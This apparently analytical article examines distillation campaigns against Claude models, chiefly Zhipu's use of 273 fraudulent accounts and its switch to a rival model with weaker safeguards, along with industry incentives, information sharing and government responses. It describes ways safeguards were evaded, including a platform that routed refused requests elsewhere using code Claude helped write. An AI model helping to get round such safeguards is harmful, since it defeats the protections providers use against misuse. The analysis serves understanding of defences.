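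According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code had already revealed another hidden defense, in which the API added descriptions of invented tools to some sessions. Such false details may spoil a harvester's data, but they could also confuse a developer trying to find out why a program behaves oddly.

Anthropic is more open about the October measures. Preserved thinking produces an error by default. The API gives no error when it drops reasoning from an unlinked account, but Anthropic's help page explains this and warns that the next response may be slower. This openness gives harvesters some information about the defenses, but they could have learned much of it by experimenting, and honest developers need it to repair their software.

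### The revenue Anthropic gave up

Harvesters pay for Claude unless they use stolen keys or cards. Anthropic said in October that it had given up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing their traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens, 许 reports.

At the standard Fable prices, a trillion tokens cost $10 million as input and $40 million as output. If the refused traffic came to five trillion tokens, it would have brought in between $50 million and $200 million, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's roughly $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The real loss may be smaller, since harvesters also used cheaper models and Anthropic saved the cost of answering the refused requests.

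Anthropic acknowledged that the industry's incentives often favor doing nothing, because defenses are expensive and distillers pay for access. If distillers switch to a model with weaker protection, the company selling that model gets the revenue Anthropic gave up.

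## Zhipu's switch to less protected models and the case for joint action

According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu, the Beijing company that sells its GLM models abroad under the name Z.ai, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to two models that its staff thought had weaker safeguards.

### The Zhipu campaign

In June 2026, Zhipu rotated its requests through 273 fraudulent accounts to collect the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. It then sent the captured traces back through Claude to clean them up for training. Over ten days, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges through this cleaning program and more than 3 million from Zhipu in total. Anthropic also says that most of the 3 million were for cleaning, which would be at least 1.5 million, but it doesn't explain why it counted only about half that many in the cleaning program. The total for 17 days in June and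 July was over 3.4 million.

If all 3 million exchanges went through the 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 a day, more than the average Alibaba account made on that campaign's busiest day. Accounts this busy are easier to notice than Moonshot's relay accounts, but a network this small is also cheap to verify. Hiring 273 people to show their faces for verification would cost $8,190 at $30 each.

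As other labs had done, Zhipu used Claude for its reasoning and also to grade other models' answers, score and filter training data, and write practice tasks with solutions and tests.

The attempt to use Fable came later, before Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Its researchers used public collections of software flaws to write capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They wanted to train on a strong model's solutions and tried Fable first, but its cyber safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. It then had another American lab's leading model solve the challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

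Anthropic doesn't explain how Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu may have kept getting a weaker model's answers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic as saying that when Fable detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is told.

Anthropic also doesn't name the other lab. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the other lab is OpenAI.

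Anthropic's account is flattering to the company because it presents its best model as the one Zhipu couldn't copy. But Anthropic also admits that Zhipu found one of its older models easier to use, which makes the account more believable. Its report includes no reply from Zhipu. *美AI巨頭指控中企竊取模型 智譜AI逆勢崛起擬雙重上市* (葉, 2026) reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie expressed deep regret when Anthropic shut down Fable worldwide in June. Anthropic says Zhipu was harvesting Opus that month.

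### What a block achieves when other models stay open

Fable's safeguards worked in the sense that Zhipu didn't get what it wanted from Fable. But Zhipu still got solutions from another leading American model, so it lost only the difference between the two models.

Suppose a lab could raise its model's score on a hacking test by 10 points with Fable's answers, by 9 with a rival's, and by 5 with those of the best older model. If only Fable is blocked, the lab loses one point. If the rival then blocks it too, the lab loses another four. If the rival blocks it and Fable doesn't, the lab stays with Fable and loses nothing. In general,

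gain to the lab = the largest value of (v − c) among all the models it can reach,

where v is what a model's answers are worth to the lab and c is the cost of the accounts, tokens and failed attempts needed to get them. Better safeguards raise c for one model, and they hurt the lab only until another model becomes the better choice.

Forcing someone onto a much weaker model can still be worthwhile. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher in an unsupported region wanted help with work on bird flu. The safeguards on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical.

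Blocking is less useful if users can switch to a model that is nearly as good. The platform for life scientists that Anthropic banned in May sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, the research continued, and the platform's developers added a test that failed if any such request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers described as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

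Harvesters can switch quickly because they already use several providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 models that DeepSeek distilled and 18 that Moonshot distilled. Both sets come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so closing accounts can't block access to it.

The agencies also allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, the safeguards that stopped Zhipu protected hacking skills but not ordinary programming or maths. Moonshot would have had to work fast, though, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, disabled it three days later and announced its return on 30 June, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Anthropic's report mentions only one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos model, apparently Zhipu's.

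### Why a provider might leave its model open

Anthropic's point about incentives, that defenses cost money and harvesters bring it in, matters more when harvesters can easily switch providers.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two providers, A and B, sell similar models. Harvesters bring in $100 million a year in profit, which the two share equally if both are open and which goes to one of them if the other blocks. Blocking costs $10 million a year. If the harvesters can use either model, they build a cheap competitor that costs A and B $80 million each in lost sales. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

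| | B blocks | B stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A blocks | A −10, B −10 | A −90, B +20 |
| A stays open | A +20, B −90 | A −30, B −30 |

Both do better if both block than if neither does, but each makes more money by staying open, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and making the defenses cheaper doesn't solve it. Even if blocking were free, A would earn $20 million by staying open while B blocks, compared with nothing if it blocked too. A penalty of more than $60 million for leaving a model open would make blocking the better choice in every case.

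The temptation is probably weaker for the largest labs. The revenue that Anthropic turned away was likely under 1 percent of its total, and OpenAI has built similar defenses without any such penalty. Both companies also worry about their reputations and the US government. The example better fits a business that sells access to other companies' models, because it earns a fee on every request and loses little if someone copies a model it doesn't own. The three agencies list such aggregators among the routes harvesters use and note that these services automatically obscure information about the user.

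### What AI companies share with each other

In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with industry partners and authorities. These are details, such as a proxy's network address, that another provider can look for in its own records.

Sharing helps because each provider can compare only the accounts it can see. Suppose an operator has 30 accounts, ten at each of three providers. Any of the 435 pairs of accounts might use the same card or address, but each provider can check only 45 pairs. Working separately, the three can check 135 pairs, less than a third of the total. For a large network spread evenly over k providers, they can check about 1/k of the pairs. The advisory recommends comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators for the same reason.

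In the cases from September, Anthropic shared its findings after investigating. It told other labs how the dating-app studio had used their models and gave Apple and Google the details of the studio's store accounts. Anthropic hasn't said when the other American lab found out about Zhipu. The timing matters because a warning while Zhipu's staff were still trying Fable could have protected the second model, whereas a warning a month later could only have helped that lab close the accounts.

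The companies have also made public accusations. OpenAI sent Congress a memo on 12 February 2026, and Google published a report on attempts to distill its models around the same time. Uren notes that all three companies said that month that Chinese firms were harvesting their models in coordinated campaigns. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). These statements put pressure on the labs they name but don't shut down any of a proxy operator's accounts.

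### What governments have done

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, addressed the issue in a White House memo of 23 April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he argued distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The government promised to share information, help develop good defensive practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed, pointing out that the last promise commits the government only to exploring measures.

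The September advisory is more practical. It recommends that AI companies look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more heavily than their price would suggest. It also recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected harvesters to make the data less valuable. This is similar to the hidden downgrades on Fable 5 that Anthropic apologized for in June, and it carries the same risk for honest customers.

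Altering answers may not work well against Zhipu, either. If one lab's model secretly gives worse solutions and a second lab's model grades them, the grader may detect the drop in quality. Zhipu already uses Opus 4.6 as a grader, and the agencies say that harvesters run quality checks to find countermeasures. So this defense also depends on what other providers do.

The main measures reach different parts of the chain:

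| Measure | Status | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing of technical indicators | In use since at least February 2026 | Proxy operators, if other providers close their accounts |
| White House memo | Issued in April | Providers, through information and advice |
| Export restrictions on Fable and Mythos | Imposed on 12 June, lifted by 30 June | The provider and, in practice, all its customers |
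| Trade blacklist for over 100 Chinese companies | Planned, then held back | Would reach the labs |
| Hagerty and Kim's amendment | Planned in June | Would reach the labs |
| Remote Access Security Act | In committee in June | Would reach providers and labs, by limiting remote use |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Issued in September | Providers, through recommendations, and six labs, by naming them |

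Only the first of these directly threatens a proxy operator's accounts, and it depends on providers acting on what they receive.

Zhipu is a useful test of how much a blacklist would achieve, because it was already on one. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. Zhipu was harvesting Claude 17 months later. The list can make chips harder to buy, but a company that reaches Claude through someone else's account doesn't need an export license. 葉 also reports that Zhipu has adapted its GLM-5 models to run on Chinese hardware, including Huawei's.

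Alibaba has more to lose from penalties because its shares trade in New York and it does business in the United States, as Anthropic noted in its June letter urging the government to "penalize bad behavior." But penalties would complicate relations with Beijing. The April memo came shortly before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing, and China's reply to the September advisory also came before planned talks, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

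Labs can also decide for themselves not to harvest rivals' outputs. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Zhang reportedly did so years before Washington threatened sanctions, so the threats can't explain his decision, but they may make it easier for managers at another company to do the same.

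### Competition, lobbying and double standards

Cooperation between rivals has its own risk, because a few companies that jointly decide who may use the best models could also shut out a start-up that threatens their business. Agreements among competitors to refuse a customer are suspect under American antitrust law. Sharing the address of a known proxy is much safer. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

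Even so, a shared list can spread mistakes. A programmer whom Anthropic wrongly bans today can move to OpenAI. If both companies automatically banned everyone on a common list, she would lose both accounts because of one company's error. Each provider would do better to treat a shared indicator as a reason to investigate, then decide for itself. This would be slower, but it would look less like a boycott.

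Joint defenses also raise a broader worry about competition. Chen and Li report that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress competition and monopolize computing power. The ministry has its own interests, but some American companies also benefit from cheap Chinese models. GLM-5.2 costs about a sixth as much to run as closed American models, according to 葉, and nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. If joint defenses slow the Chinese labs down, these start-ups may be left with worse or more expensive models. But unlike a ban on Chinese models, closing fraudulent accounts doesn't take any existing model away from them.

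Critics also see the accusations as lobbying. Anthropic supports chip export controls, and it warned in a June letter that distillation turns American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". It plainly wants to influence policy, but that doesn't make its figures wrong, and its competitors OpenAI and Google have reported similar attacks. Someone could still accept every figure in the Zhipu case and oppose the chip controls. The case most directly supports better safeguards on the second American lab's model and on Opus 4.6.

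The advisory also deserves some skepticism. Chen and Li complain that it offers no evidence. It does give long lists of models and dates, but at least one entry can't be right. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025.

The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss, because AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's complaint about harvesters using stolen keys and false identities is stronger than any suggestion that learning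 from Claude's answers is wrong in itself.

China's Commerce Ministry adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. This comparison is often weak, since Chinese labs publish many of their models for others to download and build on. xAI is a better example because, according to 葉, Elon Musk confirmed in federal court that the company had partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok. The September advisory lists Grok among the victims of Chinese distillation. If the United States punished distillation as such, it would have to explain why xAI was exempt. A law against gaining access with stolen credentials or false identities would avoid that problem and could also be used against the proxy operators.
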